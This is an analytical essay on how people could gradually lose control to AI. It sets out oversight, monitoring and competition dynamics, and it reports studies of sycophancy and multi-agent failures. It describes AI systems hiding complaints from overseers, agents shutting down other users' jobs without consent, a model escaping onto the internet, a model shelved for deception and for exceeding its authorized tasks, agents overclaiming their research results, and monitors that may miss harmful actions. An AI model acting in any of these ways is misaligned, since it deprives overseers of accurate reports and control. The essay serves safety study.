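People can steer a reward-seeking system only while somebody can tell good work from work that merely looks good. Judging the work is one of four abilities that oversight depends on. Suppose a city council lets an AI system run its buses, and the system cuts the night routes. To oversee it, the council has to be able to:

- see that the routes are gone
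- understand why the system cut them and what is likely to follow
- judge whether the cut is good for residents
- change the decision, by restoring the routes or replacing the system

In *What failure looks like*, people lose the ability to see, understand and judge what is happening before they lose the power to act. An AI running a city's buses, for example, might hide complaints from stranded night nurses, make the network so complicated that nobody can tell what restoring a route would do, and convince the council that residents like the new timetable. The council could still restore the routes but would see no reason to. People lose that power only in Part II, when machines ignore leaders' orders.

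In the 2025 account, everyone might know exactly what has happened and still be unable to change it. Suppose residents want the night buses back. They have lost their leverage, because the drivers who could once have gone on strike have been replaced and the city no longer depends on residents' taxes. Or suppose the council wants the buses back. It still has the power to restore them, but paying for them would drive automated businesses to the next city. A deal with neighboring cities would fix the council's problem, but residents would still have little to bargain with.

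The accounts overlap more than this suggests, because Kulveit and colleagues also expect markets too fast and laws too complex for people to follow. They also describe how automation could give leaders more control. If people manage to control AI officials, those officials won't take bribes, build their own power bases or refuse orders on principle. A mayor with such a staff could change the bus timetable in an afternoon. But if the mayor didn't want to change it, residents would be worse off than before, because no official would stall on the residents' behalf.

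### The immune-system problem

Christiano's "immune systems" against influence-seeking work only while the inspectors know more than the systems they inspect. If people lose that advantage, they have to rely on AI inspectors. These inspectors could seek influence themselves, or the systems they inspect could take them over and use them to gain more influence.

People may keep the advantage for longer than this suggests. An auditor who can see the bank statements doesn't have to be cleverer than the accountant. People can run an AI system thousands of times on invented situations, wipe its memory between runs and look at its internal activity. Højmark and colleagues used this kind of advantage when they gave copies of o3 different beliefs about its grader and compared the results. This advantage will shrink if models learn to recognize such tests, but it won't disappear as soon as a model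 surpasses its inspectors in chemistry or law.

AI inspectors can also fail together without any of them seeking influence, so adding inspectors helps only to the extent that they make different mistakes. Suppose two AI inspectors each miss one harmful action in ten, so that 100 out of 1,000 get past the first. If the second inspector's mistakes are unrelated to the first's, 10 get past both. If similar training has given them the same blind spots, all 100 do.

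The human advantage shows some signs of narrowing. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* describes an internal experiment on difficult decisions about what to do next in real research sessions. Anthropic's Claude model matched the human researcher's judgment 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% by April 2026. Choosing an experiment and catching a dishonest colleague are different skills, but they draw on much of the same knowledge.

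One way to keep the advantage is to limit the capabilities of the systems under inspection. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed in November 2026 that AI companies adopt common capability limits and not cross each one until they can understand and monitor AI behavior well enough. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, welcomed the idea on behalf of Anthropic but saw drawbacks in one of the proposed measures, a score of how well a model predicts text, taken before its later training.

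### Too fast, too large or too complex?

Kulveit and colleagues write that close supervision may not preserve human influence, because AI labor will probably be "far too fast, large and complex for humans to oversee". They cite Christiano's essay, which supports the point about complexity, since people in it lose track of which repairs would help. Christiano writes much less about speed or volume, and his main worry is that the supervised systems are working against their supervisors.

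That difference matters because honest work is much easier to supervise in bulk. A factory doesn't test every light bulb. Suppose an AI system makes a million decisions a week and people check 500 of them at random:

| How common the fault is | Chance that the sample contains at least one |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100 decisions | over 99% |
| 1 in 10,000 | about 5% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.05% |

A high volume of decisions stops people from noticing rare faults, though it doesn't by itself hide common ones. Missing a rare fault is serious if a single bad decision could do permanent damage. Speed is also a problem for decisions that can't be reversed, such as launching a missile, but not for ones like a council's timetable, which can be corrected the following week.

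Complexity is a worse problem, because the table's figures hold only if reviewers recognize the faults they see. If they don't, they could check all million decisions and find nothing. Kulveit and colleagues suggest that reviewing an AI system's decisions may then require more AI. Relying on AI for review raises Christiano's immune-system problem, even if no system is trying to hide anything.

### Kings who reign but do not rule

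Human overseers can keep their official role after losing the power to change things. Kulveit and colleagues imagine politicians who still officially make the laws but ask AI systems which laws to pass, how to write them and what existing laws mean. People would "nominally maintain sovereignty", in the paper's phrase, but would no longer make the real decisions.

Jan Kulveit defended this picture with the example of the British monarchy. Britain's tax authority, His Majesty's Revenue and Customs, descends from customs collectors who date back to about the 13th century. The king then had a large say in what they charged and could spend the money. Today's king has practically no say in what the authority charges or how the money is spent, though it still works in his name.

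A commenter objected that kings didn't lose their power quietly. Charles I fought Parliament and was beheaded in 1649. James II defied Parliament again and lost his throne in 1688. The American colonies broke away after a war fought partly over taxes, and the French beheaded Louis XVI. Later British monarchs gave up their remaining power when Parliament asked, because they had seen what happened to kings who refused. By this analogy, AI systems would take some countries by force and the others would surrender, which is much closer to an ordinary AI takeover.

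The objection is right about how the crown lost most of its power, but the right to refuse a law later fell out of use without being abolished. Every British law still formally needs royal approval, yet no monarch has withheld it since Queen Anne in 1708, and a king who tried to now would probably lose the right. The comparison therefore shows that formal authority can outlive real control by centuries, so the fact that humans still sign a country's laws doesn't show that they still control it. But the comparison is poor evidence that control can slip away without anybody taking it, because Parliament wanted the power and had an army.

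The same commenter thought persuasion played a smaller part. Most of the best writers were commoners, and some of the aristocrats who read them became sincerely convinced that the people should have more say. AI systems that write the most engaging books and films might talk people into giving up power in the same way. But the French court put up with Voltaire partly because nobody on its own side was as witty. The commenter suggested that with AI, a group that paid for only 1% of the content might make it about as entertaining as the rest, so people who preferred its pro-human message could choose it. This protects people's judgment only if they recognize which message is in their interest.

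### Delegation inside AI companies

AI companies are a good place to look for early signs of these failures because they give AI an unusually large share of their own work. In September 2026, Anthropic published *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which covers how much of the company's research AI performs, how well people oversee AI agents, and how the company divides its computing power. According to a Reuters report published by KSL, *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*, Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development in August and collaborated on more than 90%. Claude wasn't fully autonomous in any of the work measured.

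On a six-level scale from the research group Epoch AI, AI "leads" a task when it does most of the work from a high-level instruction while people only supervise. A Chinese news report, IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), explains how Anthropic arrived at the 26% figure. The company drew about 15,000 tasks from July's work records, Slack messages and other documents, and sorted them into 542 categories at several levels of detail. Claude then investigated how people and AI carried out the tasks, and a separate Claude model rated the level of automation. By this measure, the share was below 1% in February.

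A second Claude can catch the first one's mistakes, but both may miss the same ones, like the inspectors above. The estimate also covers only one company, which has built its workflows around AI. It measures who does the work, which shows how much now depends on people's ability to understand and judge AI work, but it doesn't measure whether the supervisors could explain that work or judge it well.

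The oversight figures indicate how much of AI agents' work people see. In August, about 30,000 agents were at work on Anthropic's main internal platform at any one time, and an automated monitor screened each action before it happened. It blocked about one in 47,000 of more than a billion decisions, or over 21,000 in the month. Other monitors check finished work and, according to IT之家, flag around 100,000 transcripts a week. The most urgent of these, about 50, go to a person, which is roughly one flagged transcript in 2,000. The automated immune system that Christiano described therefore already exists. The low rate of blocked actions could mean that dangerous ones are rare or that the monitor misses many of them.

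The volume of AI output is also a problem for ordinary staff. In *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (2026), Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues found that even non-technical employees would need half their work week to read everything their Claude agents produce. Employees have responded by building tools that summarize and monitor the agents' work. Nothing is hidden from them, which fits the 2025 account better than the 2019 one, but they increasingly see the work through these tools.

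People outside an AI company see less than its staff do. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, spent about 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing its staff. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) presents its main conclusions about risk openly, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. In this case, commercial secrecy rather than a deceptive AI limited what the public could see. Much of the redacted evidence also had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organizations remained quite uncertain even though they had access to it.

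The UK AI Security Institute reported in December 2026 that AI models' visible reasoning is becoming a weaker basis for oversight.

People's ability to judge AI work has held up better, at least where they know the work well. In October 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) tested six models on 11 tasks that Epoch AI's own staff do, such as graphic design and planning research. By Epoch's standards for human work, the two leading models scored 65% on average. *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026) concluded that AI could "not yet" automate the staff's jobs. The researchers knew the work well enough to define a good result and to tell how far the models fell short of it.

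The models may be worse judges, at least of their own work. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) asked agents to discover a training method as good as one human researchers had recently published. The best attempt achieved 15% of the human method's gain. Their short answer to the title's question was "Not yet, but it will claim otherwise". A company that relied on AI to grade AI research could easily overestimate its progress.

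The power to change course is the hardest to measure, because a company that keeps going may be unable to stop or may prefer not to. On September 12, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry to slow its improvement of AI. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports METR's estimate that Anthropic was by then improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. Presumably, Amodei could have slowed his own company, but it would have borne the disadvantage alone. Anthropic wrote that it would expect its figures to shift if companies coordinated on the pace of development.

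## What each account assumes about competition

Both accounts of how people lose control depend on competitive pressure, such as the ground Anthropic would have lost to its rivals if it had slowed down alone. The 2025 account depends on this pressure far more, because competition is its main cause of the loss of control. In Christiano's account, competition is only one reason why nobody stops in time, so the account would be less affected if competition turned out to be weak.

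*What failure looks like* even describes competition as a protection at one point. Christiano writes that influence-seekers can come to dominate a system "unless there is competition or a successful effort to suppress them", so a rival that profits from exposing a cheat is useful.

### Firms, states and ideas

Competition between firms is the most familiar kind. A company can run as many copies of a trained AI system as its computers allow, whereas a human expert takes years to train. Kulveit and colleagues add that employers must provide people with minimum wages, safe workplaces and social security contributions, but have almost no comparable obligations for AI. Some of AI's advantage therefore comes from the law, which governments can change. Expectations also lead employers to adopt AI. A student who thinks AI will soon read X-rays won't spend ten years learning to do it, and hospitals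 that then can't find radiologists will buy the AI.

States face similar pressure, since a country that relies on people for its defense or economic planning may lose ground to one that gives AI more power. But competition between states is less fierce than competition between firms, because states rarely cease to exist. A shop that charges 10% more than its rivals may close within two years, while a country that grows more slowly than its neighbors can stay independent for centuries if nobody invades it. Competition between states is also harder to restrain, because no one can impose the same rule on every government at once, as a government can on shops.

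Ideas compete as well. Once AI does the work and the fighting, a community could adopt beliefs that are terrible for its members without losing out to its neighbors.

The most important beliefs here are those that justify handing over power, such as the view that AI systems are humanity's rightful successors. Davidson suggests how rivalry over status might spread them. A group might accept an extra 1% risk of catastrophe after 20 years if it could raise its relative status by 5% in the meantime. If every group makes that trade, they all bear the extra risk without gaining relative status. Davidson doubts that most people would accept it, because people who expect long and very comfortable lives have a lot to lose. But if they did, it would be hard to negotiate a way out, because ideas have no representatives who could sign a treaty.

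### A tax paid once or forever

The harm competition does to careful people depends on the alignment tax, which is what they give up by using an aligned or supervised system instead of the most competitive one. Ryan Greenblatt and David Krueger, who coauthored the 2025 paper, argued about this in the paper's comments.

Krueger proposed a simple model with two teams of people and AI systems. The people in team A ask their AI to make the team as powerful as possible by the end of the week. The people in team B ask for the same thing, but only if they are sure to stay in charge. The more powerful team survives. Krueger predicted that team A would win and that its people would no longer be in charge.

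Greenblatt asked why only one team would survive, how much power team B loses relative to team A, and whether it keeps losing more. He argued that if people have solved alignment, team B's AI can pursue power exactly as team A's does and still let people decide what to do with it in the end. Team B's extra cost is keeping those people alive, which is small because feeding everyone on Earth takes about 1% of world output today. Another commenter replied that keeping people as comfortable as they are now would cost more like 100% of today's output. That is true, but if the economy grew a hundredfold, the same standard of living would take only about 1% of output.

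Greenblatt also worked through a case where people haven't solved alignment. A and B are now AI companies, and B is equally likely to start anywhere from three months behind to three months ahead. B spends an extra month on safety, so it wins the race only if it started more than a month ahead, which has a 1 in 3 chance. If the safety work succeeds half the time, B has a 1 in 6 chance of winning with an aligned system, compared with 1 in 2 if safety had required no extra work. This is a large drop, but it comes from a single delay. If two further generations of AI each delayed B by another month, it would have no chance of winning, because no head start in the model is longer than three months.

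The difference is just as large if both groups survive. Suppose they start equal, and the careful group either loses 20% once and then grows at the same rate as the other, or falls 5% further behind every year:

| Years | Careful group's share after a one-time 20% loss | Careful group's share if it falls 5% further behind each year |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 44% | 37% |
| 20 | 44% | 26% |
| 50 | 44% | 7% |
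| 100 | 44% | 0.6% |

The careful group in the last column might not feel poor, because if the other group grows by 10% a year, the careful group still grows by 4.5% and is nine times as rich after 50 years as at the start. A recurring tax does little harm if it shrinks fast enough. If the yearly loss starts at 5% and halves every year, the careful group permanently keeps about 47%.

Krueger expects a permanent tax mainly because he thinks good evidence that an AI system is aligned will stay extremely expensive. Even if a system is perfectly aligned, its owners can't safely rely on it until they have that evidence, and people who decide that a system seems fine and release it will get ahead. He also imagines an honest AI telling its owners that it can build a successor that would win them the competition but has only a 90% chance of being aligned. They might well say yes. Owners who take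 that gamble seven times have a 48% chance of still having an aligned system.

Greenblatt thinks that once AI systems are aligned well enough, they will help keep their successors aligned, so the main competitive disadvantage of aligning them comes early. He adds that even a permanent disadvantage wouldn't produce the failure the 2025 paper describes, because the failure would then come from somebody using misaligned AI. This seems right about Krueger's gamble, but less so about the disadvantage of keeping humans involved, since people take time to review decisions even when the AI making them is aligned. Greenblatt's answer is that the human owners don't have to review the decisions, because what matters is who gets to spend the profits.

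### Copying the winning strategy

Greenblatt's view draws on an idea from game theory. In tic-tac-toe, the second player can't have a strategy that guarantees a win. If there were one, the first player could make any opening move and then use that strategy, since an extra mark on the board never hurts.

Christiano (2019), in *The strategy-stealing assumption*, applies this to AI. He assumes that for any strategy an unaligned AI could use to influence the long-run future, a similarly sized group of people could use an analogous one to gain a similar amount of flexible influence, meaning influence they can use for whatever they later decide they want. For example, if an unaligned AI would get rich by building datacenters, people with aligned AI could do the same and save the profits until they know what to do with them. The alignment tax would then be close to zero, and people who start with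 half of the world's resources would keep roughly half of the influence.

In the comments, the computer scientist Wei Dai objected that people make mistakes an ideal strategist wouldn't make. He argued that an AI that defers to people has to respect those mistakes, while an unaligned AI can take advantage of them. He added that people can't copy a strategy that is too subtle for them to understand. Christiano replied that people wouldn't choose the individual steps. They would ask for something like "acquire flexible influence that I can use to get what I want", and the AI would work out the rest.

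Wei Dai pointed out that Christiano's earlier proposals had AI systems follow much narrower wishes, such as scheduling an appointment without inconveniencing anyone. He suspected Christiano of relying on narrow wishes to argue that the systems were safe and on broad ones to argue that they could compete. Christiano answered that the narrow versions were steps in training and that the finished system would be more capable. Wei Dai and another commenter still found this confusing. Their worry matters for the 2025 account because owners who ask their AI to acquire influence for them have very little left to oversee, and have already given up most of the decisions that Kulveit and colleagues worry about losing.

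People also care about things other than long-run influence. Suppose unaligned AI holds 1% of the world's resources and spends all of it on shaping the future, while people hold 99% and spend a tenth of theirs that way. The AI ends up with about 10% of the influence. Christiano considers this a one-time advantage, and thinks a human majority might win back the lost influence, for example by taxing savers.

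That is correct if people set aside a tenth of their wealth and never touch it, but not if they keep spending part of their income. Suppose all assets earn 10% a year, the AI reinvests everything it earns, and people spend half of what they earn. The AI's share of wealth rises from 1% to about 9% after 50 years and to 51% after a century. People's ordinary spending keeps reducing their share, even though every AI system that works for them is aligned.

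Christiano accepted that the assumption could also fail if people gave their resources to an unaligned AI because it seemed like a good idea at the time. Even if the assumption is true, people only get a share in proportion to what they already have. A nurse with a salary but no savings has nothing for an aligned AI to invest once the salary stops. The assumption therefore protects owners much better than workers, which points toward power concentration.

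### Could a few leaders agree to stop?

If competition harms everyone, including the winners, the people in charge have a reason to end it. Davidson thinks this would be fairly easy. A few countries and a few companies lead in AI, so only a few dozen people would have to agree. If they have solved alignment, honest AI systems can tell them what is coming and help them negotiate. The people in charge also deal with one another repeatedly, so they can punish anyone who breaks a promise.

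A standard game with hypothetical payoffs shows what such a deal needs. Two countries each gain 3 a year if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gains 5 and the other gains nothing. In any single year, racing pays better whatever the other country does. Over many years, each can threaten to race forever once it catches the other cheating. If leaders value each year at a fraction *w* of the year before, and it takes *k* years to detect cheating, neither gains by cheating as long as

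*w*ᵏ ≥ 0.5

Leaders who value next year at 90% of this year can keep the deal even if cheating takes six years to detect, but those who value it at 60%, perhaps because they face an election, need to detect cheating within one year. If a country can gain a permanent lead before anyone catches it, the threat of retaliation won't deter it.

Davidson also tried to argue the other side. A country's AI would have to inspect a rival's training data and code to check that the rival's AI will keep a commitment. The rival would refuse, because it can't verify the inspector either. In democracies, checks and balances require hundreds of people to agree instead of dozens. Leaders who expect to survive in comfort also may not try very hard.

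Better inspection would help with the first of these problems, and governments could work on it before they agree to stop anything. *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* makes a related argument for "building the brakes", meaning that societies should make it possible to slow down in case stronger evidence shows they need to. Amodei and Pachocki already want the industry to hold back together, but their companies have kept releasing new models.

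Davidson's argument is strong against the claim that everybody loses control. But a deal among a few dozen leaders would most likely protect those leaders' interests, so the argument is much less reassuring for the rest of the population.

### Teams of well-behaved agents

Researchers have begun to test whether AI systems that each do their job can still produce bad results together. Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026), in *Worse Together*, gave users with different goals a shared resource that couldn't satisfy all of them. Either one AI agent acted for everyone, or each user had a separate agent and the agents could message one another. They ran 77 scenarios in four settings, with up to five leading models. The table shows results for Claude Opus 5 in three of the settings, as a percentage of the best possible outcome or, for the clinic, of urgent patients seen in time without another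 patient losing out:

| Shared resource | One agent for everyone | One agent per user | One agent per user, with the best fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing budget | 64% | 30% | better than one agent for 4 or 8 users |
| Queue for software changes | 92% | 81% | 97% |
| Clinic calendar | 84.3% | 70.5% | 95.3% |

In the fourth setting, agents arranged group meals and trips, and a single agent honored one user's special request about twice as often as a team did.

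Some of the behavior looked like rivalry. When agents shared a computing budget, the GPT and Qwen models shut down or shrank other users' jobs without consent about four to seven times per run, while Claude Opus 5 never did. But rivalry doesn't explain most of the failures. As teams grew from four to sixteen, the share of GPT-5.6-sol agents that did anything fell from 82% to 25%. In the meal and trip setting, the special request almost always reached the agent that placed the final order, but often too late for the agent to read it before ordering. Blocking the order until the agent had read its messages fixed 73% of Opus 5's failed runs, compared with 46% for retrying.

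In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) removed the conflict between users. A single Claude agent, or a team of one manager and eight programmers running on the same model, had to build software with two goals that couldn't both be met. In one task, the software decided which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a deadly reaction to infection. It was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost below $1,000 per patient. Treatment cost $4,000 and sending a patient home cost $500. With 28 cases among 100 patients, the software had to treat at least 27 patients to meet the first goal, which brought the average cost to at least $1,445.

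The teams sacrificed more patients to save money than single agents did. With Claude Mythos Preview, the most capable model in the study, the team caught 59 percentage points fewer of the sepsis cases than the single agent. On a second task, recommending news without spreading misinformation, the same model had the smallest gap, at 3 points. So a company can't predict how a team will behave from how capable its members are, or from the team's record on another task.

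Srinivasan and colleagues traced much of the sepsis gap to *diffusion of responsibility*, in which everyone leaves a problem to someone else. Team members stuck to their own part of the program, tested the whole system less often, and were less likely to fix it when they saw that it was missing patients. These behaviors statistically accounted for 84% of the gap on the sepsis task and a smaller share on the news task. Group chats and mutual reviews didn't reliably help. The most reliable remedy was to put one agent in charge of safety and have the manager write down the safety requirements.

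Both experiments support the 2025 claim that checking AI systems one at a time isn't enough, but they provide less evidence about competition. Agents that failed didn't go bankrupt, and successful ones didn't get more resources in the next round, so nothing selected for ruthlessness. The sepsis teams had no rivals and still did worse than a single agent, which suggests that some of the drift Kulveit and colleagues attribute to competition could happen without it. That is partly good news, because better instructions closed many of these gaps, and appointing a safety lead is much easier than ending an arms race. But nobody has the authority to appoint one for rival companies in different countries.

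### OpenAI's pauses

The 2025 account requires competition so strong that a leading AI company should find it very hard to stop. OpenAI paused some of its work twice between August and October 2026. On August 18, it announced a two-week pause of some reinforcement learning. It released its next major model on September 3, as Axios reported in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). From September 20 to October 1, it paused training and evaluation of its most capable models because a research model had gained limited internet access, according to its November statement *Managing frontier AI risk*.

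Reuters reported on September 28 that OpenAI had also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October, after it fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble staying within the tasks users had authorized.

So competition doesn't force a company to ignore every warning, but these delays were short. The two pauses totaled about 25 days, or 7% of a year, and the first affected only part of the training. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November. A company with a strong position can absorb that once. If it had to pause for 25 days every year while its rivals kept working, the setback could resemble the yearly 5% loss that leaves a careful group with 7% after half a century.

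OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* describes how the company monitors everything its models do and requires each to pass an alignment evaluation before staff can use it. The company has said that its stricter requirements slow its releases. This supports Krueger's view that each round of checking takes time and resources, though it may take less as the company automates it, and rivals who adopt the same checks will bear the same burden.

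OpenAI also had commercial reasons to act. Customers don't want a model that deceives them or exceeds its instructions, and a model that escapes onto the internet could ruin the company. These pauses are therefore good evidence about Christiano's kind of failure, where a system visibly misbehaves and its maker has to decide whether to stop. They provide little evidence about the obedient manager at the furniture chain, which passes every alignment test. A company that paused it to keep people involved would be giving up a product that works.

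## Whether aligned AI advisers would let people notice and reverse the drift

The directors of the furniture chain have not seen their obedient manager fail a test, but they could ask it whether they are losing control. A system that can run the company can probably also predict what will happen as their checks on it shrink, and an honest one would tell them. Ryan Greenblatt and Tom Davidson both use this argument against the 2025 account. Christiano made a narrower version of it in 2021, arguing that an aligned chief executive would warn its board.

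### Six premises

Suppose a prime minister is deciding whether to let AI systems run most of the civil service. For AI advice to prevent a loss of control, all of these have to be true:

1. Capable and truthful AI advisers exist.
2. The prime minister can consult them, and does.
3. They foresee that the plan would leave people unable to change course later.
4. The prime minister believes them.
5. The prime minister acts on the warning.
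6. The action still works.

If each of the six premises independently had a 90% chance of being true, there would be about a 53% chance that all of them were. But one failure doesn't have to be final, because a prime minister who ignores the warning in March can ask again in September.

Greenblatt expects people to train AI systems as advisers and ask them what would happen under different ways of governing AI. If the advisers predict that one arrangement would leave humans with no power, he expects people to choose another. He is very skeptical that people would solve single-single alignment but never ask. Davidson applies the same reasoning to heads of state and the chief executives of AI companies, arguing that they will want truthful AI and be able to get it, so they will know about their own disempowerment in advance.

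In Greenblatt's version, shareholders, board members and ministers want to keep their own power, and he expects that to be enough for some of them to keep it. They don't have to care about the public, or even cooperate. They can let AI make nearly all the decisions, as long as they sometimes ask whether they will remain in charge. He admits that, in principle, everyone's pursuit of power could do so much damage to everyone else that they all end up with almost nothing, but he hasn't seen a plausible story in which that happens.

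### Would honest advisers be available?

Davidson tried to argue against his own view. An AI company might not want to sell a system that is frank about the harm the company is doing. Governments might prefer systems that flatter their motives and justify their competitive behavior. A company that won't admit that its AI subtly distorts the truth could leave even its own executives without an honest adviser.

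He found this more convincing than he had expected, but still not very likely. AI has to be truthful wherever people can check it, and that truthfulness may carry over to subjects where they can't. Employees also have good reasons to want the truth, and a company can keep an honest model for internal use even if it sells a flattering one.

Jan Kulveit asked who the "we" is that would be asking the AI advisers. He imagined a user whose helpful, honest AI confirms that society is on a path to gradual disempowerment and that avoiding it would take a massive reform of government. But the AI can't advise on anything that might destabilize the government, because that would be illegal and government-aligned overseers are monitoring it, so it offers mental health advice instead.

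The adviser in this joke has still delivered the warning, which is most of what Greenblatt's argument requires. It could presumably also help with lawful reform, such as drafting a bill or organizing a petition. But somebody has to decide where lawful reform ends and destabilization begins, and in Kulveit's example the government itself needs reforming. Removing the restriction altogether would be risky, since an AI that helps anyone restructure a state will also help someone planning a coup.

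### Would they see it coming?

A commenter who tried to reconstruct Kulveit's view suggested that companies may build AI that is superhuman at most work but poor at problems like this one. Companies train for what sells, and a slow change in who controls a society is hard to learn about from existing data. A forecaster can practice on elections and interest rates because the results arrive within months, but nobody can check a forecast about who will control the civil service in 2060 until it is too late for the result to be useful.

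The same commenter gave the opposing view that if highly capable AI can't see the problem, people can't either, so there would be little point in them working on it.

People have already noticed the drift in outline. Kulveit and colleagues published a warning about it in 2025, which any AI adviser can read. But a prime minister needs more specific advice. Automating the office that issues fishing licenses doesn't end democracy, and neither does automating the next office, so a useful adviser has to identify the point at which the government should stop. Davidson thought advisers were more likely to give enough warning if everybody was going to die than if the future was only going to be much worse than it could have been.

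### The law of conservation of wisdom

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, argued both sides of the question in a comment on the 2025 paper and wrote that he wasn't sure what he thought. For the pessimistic side, he proposed a "Law of Conservation of Wisdom", the idea that an AI that satisfies unwise people's preferences won't create the wisdom they lack.

Byrnes gave several examples. If an AI gets a reputation for talking religious fundamentalists out of their faith, fundamentalists won't use it. Hugo Chávez, the former president of Venezuela, could have consulted the best economists, and Byrnes thinks they would all have told him that price controls would hurt the country. Chávez imposed them anyway. Someone who badly wants to believe something might watch two AIs debate it and come away with better excuses for believing it.

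Byrnes's best example comes from early in the COVID-19 pandemic, when US officials blocked testing that could have helped track the virus. An AI would have advised against that if anyone had asked whether it was a good idea, but Byrnes doubts anyone would have. Junior officials would have asked what the standard procedure was, and senior ones would have asked which decision was least likely to embarrass them. An aligned AI could have answered both questions honestly and well without changing the outcome.

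Byrnes also questions the inference, which he attributes to Christiano, that if people end up miserable or dead despite chances to change things, their AI can't have been aligned with them. People want conflicting things. A voter may want low taxes now and a good pension later, and an adviser can change the voter's mind just by choosing which to mention. If the voter mostly wants not to think about pensions, an AI that never raises the subject is following that preference, even if the voter retires poor.

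Developers could build AI that gives more weight to the preferences people would endorse after careful thought. Byrnes calls this a wisdom-enhancing AI and thinks it would be good, but people who aren't yet wise will decide whether to use it. An AI designed to change its users' minds is also less clearly under their control. Kulveit, who has written about people's conflicting values, doesn't trust the answer that future AI will resolve this. He concedes that today's models already do a lot of this kind of weighing, with sometimes surprisingly sane results.

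David Duvenaud, a University of Toronto computer scientist who coauthored the 2025 paper, used to lead a team evaluating alignment at Anthropic, according to 80,000 Hours' interview with him. He connected the law to politics, asking why leaders so often appoint bad advisers, or listen to them, if good advice is enough to prevent disaster.

An insecure leader has reason to prefer a loyal mediocrity to a brilliant minister, who could become a rival. That reason may not apply to an aligned AI, which doesn't want the leader's job. But leaders also choose advisers who agree with them, and AI makes that easier. Presidents who dislike an answer can reword the question until they get one they prefer, and no one else needs to hear the first answer.

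### What flattering advice does to people

Researchers have studied a small version of this problem called *sycophancy*, an AI system's tendency to agree with or flatter its users instead of being accurate.

*A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) examines how true examples could mislead a reasonable person. Suppose you are trying to guess a hidden rule about sets of three numbers. You suspect that all three must be even, but the rule allows any three numbers. If someone showed you sets at random, only one in eight would be all even, so seeing one would be good evidence for your guess. Starting from 50%, you should be 89% confident after one all-even set and over 98% confident after two. But an AI that picks examples to fit your guess will show you even numbers whatever the rule is, so you become almost certain from examples that provide no evidence.

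In the paper's experiment, people who used an ordinary GPT model grew more confident by an average of 5.4 points between the first and third rounds, a small change that varied a lot from person to person. People who saw random examples had to deal with numbers that contradicted their expectations. A prime minister who asks for examples of successful automation is in much the same position as the people who used the GPT model.

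*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) found that sycophantic AI can worsen people's judgment about their relationships, and that people like such AI. In two studies, participants rated themselves 13% more likely to use the AI again for similar questions if it had been sycophantic.

The best evidence for the optimists is a much broader experiment in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026). In it, 1,500 people each made ten decisions from a set of 30, such as how to invest, whether to support a public policy and how much money to share with someone else. Participants first stated which way they were leaning. Some then discussed the decision with an AI model before everyone decided.

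The model was sycophantic, giving 63% more arguments for the user's initial leaning than against it. Even so, people who initially leaned in opposite directions ended up 0.22 standard deviations closer together than those who had no AI to talk to. On questions with a correct answer, talking to the AI improved accuracy by 0.12 standard deviations, roughly enough to move an average participant from the 50th percentile to the 55th. Conlon and Schwardmann had asked 249 researchers for predictions beforehand, and 82% expected the AI to push people's views apart.

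Conlon and Schwardmann think users expect some flattery and correct for it. If a friend always rates restaurants one star too high, you can subtract a star and still learn where to eat. When the researchers told the model to flatter people more than usual, the model pulled users together less, but it didn't push them apart compared with having no AI. Users also found this version less useful and less enjoyable.

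That last result doesn't necessarily conflict with the 13% figure, because the studies made different comparisons. Conlon and Schwardmann compared the normal amount of flattery with a larger amount, while the 2025 study, as they describe it, compared a flattering AI with one designed to do the opposite. People may like about as much flattery as they already get.

The law of conservation of wisdom is therefore too strong if taken literally, because people got useful information from an AI slanted toward what they already wanted to do. Conlon and Schwardmann also found no sign that people avoided AI for the decisions where it would have changed their minds most. But few participants had a career or a religion that depended on the answer, as Chávez and the fundamentalists did, and none chose between an honest adviser and a flattering one.

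### Advice in ordinary life

Many people already ask AI for advice. In a Gallup survey of more than 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries, 68% had asked AI for advice and 33% had used it as a companion (Gault, *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions*, 2026). In a British poll by the Social Market Foundation, more than half of the adults who had asked AI for personal or relationship advice found it more helpful than their friends or family (Christian Daily International, *AI beats family, friends for personal advice among many users*, 2026).

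The second premise, that people will consult AI, seems fairly likely to hold for ordinary problems. It is harder to tell whether they will judge the advice well, since a person can find bad advice helpful.

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used a privacy-preserving tool to look for harm in 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude. Duvenaud and his coauthor Raymond Douglas also worked on the study. The paper, *Who's in Charge?*, defines people as "situationally disempowered" to the extent that they have false beliefs about reality, make value judgments that aren't really their own, or act against their own values. For example, someone who cares about a local forest might ask AI to write their comment on a plan to clear it, then submit a comment that doesn't reflect their view.

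The researchers usually couldn't see what users did next, so they mostly measured the potential for disempowerment. The most common severe risk, distorting the user's picture of reality, appeared in fewer than one in 1,000 conversations. Rates were higher when people asked about relationships, lifestyle or health. Some users had Claude write sequences of romantic messages, with instructions on when to send them. A few later regretted sending such messages, and one wrote "it wasn't me".

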